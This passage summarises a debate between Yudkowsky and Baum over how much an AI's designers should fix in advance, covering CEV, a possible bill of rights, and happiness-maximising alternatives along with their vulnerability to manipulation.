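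Yudkowsky resists writing even a short bill of rights into the starting procedure. He argues that programmers who did so would be taking over the world, and guesses that he would get at least three of ten rights wrong. He expects the procedure that replaces CEV to include such a bill, based on humanity's extrapolated wishes. Yet his own starting procedure already relies on judgments made outside it, including that everyone living should count and that programmers deserve no extra votes. He admits that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision". So he and Baum differ mainly over how much designers should settle in advance.

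Baum describes two ways designers could settle more. They could ignore what people value and have the AI maximise happiness. Changing people's values would then no longer affect the result, but someone could still create beings with a greater capacity for happiness, or lobby over how the AI measures it. Alternatively, the AI could mainly maximise happiness and follow society's values wherever doing so reduces happiness only slightly. That would limit the damage from manipulation, but it would also limit everyone's honest influence and give people even more reason to fight over the definition of happiness. A ban on gaining influence by killing would override far fewer people's wishes, but it would not settle whether facts or discussion should come first.
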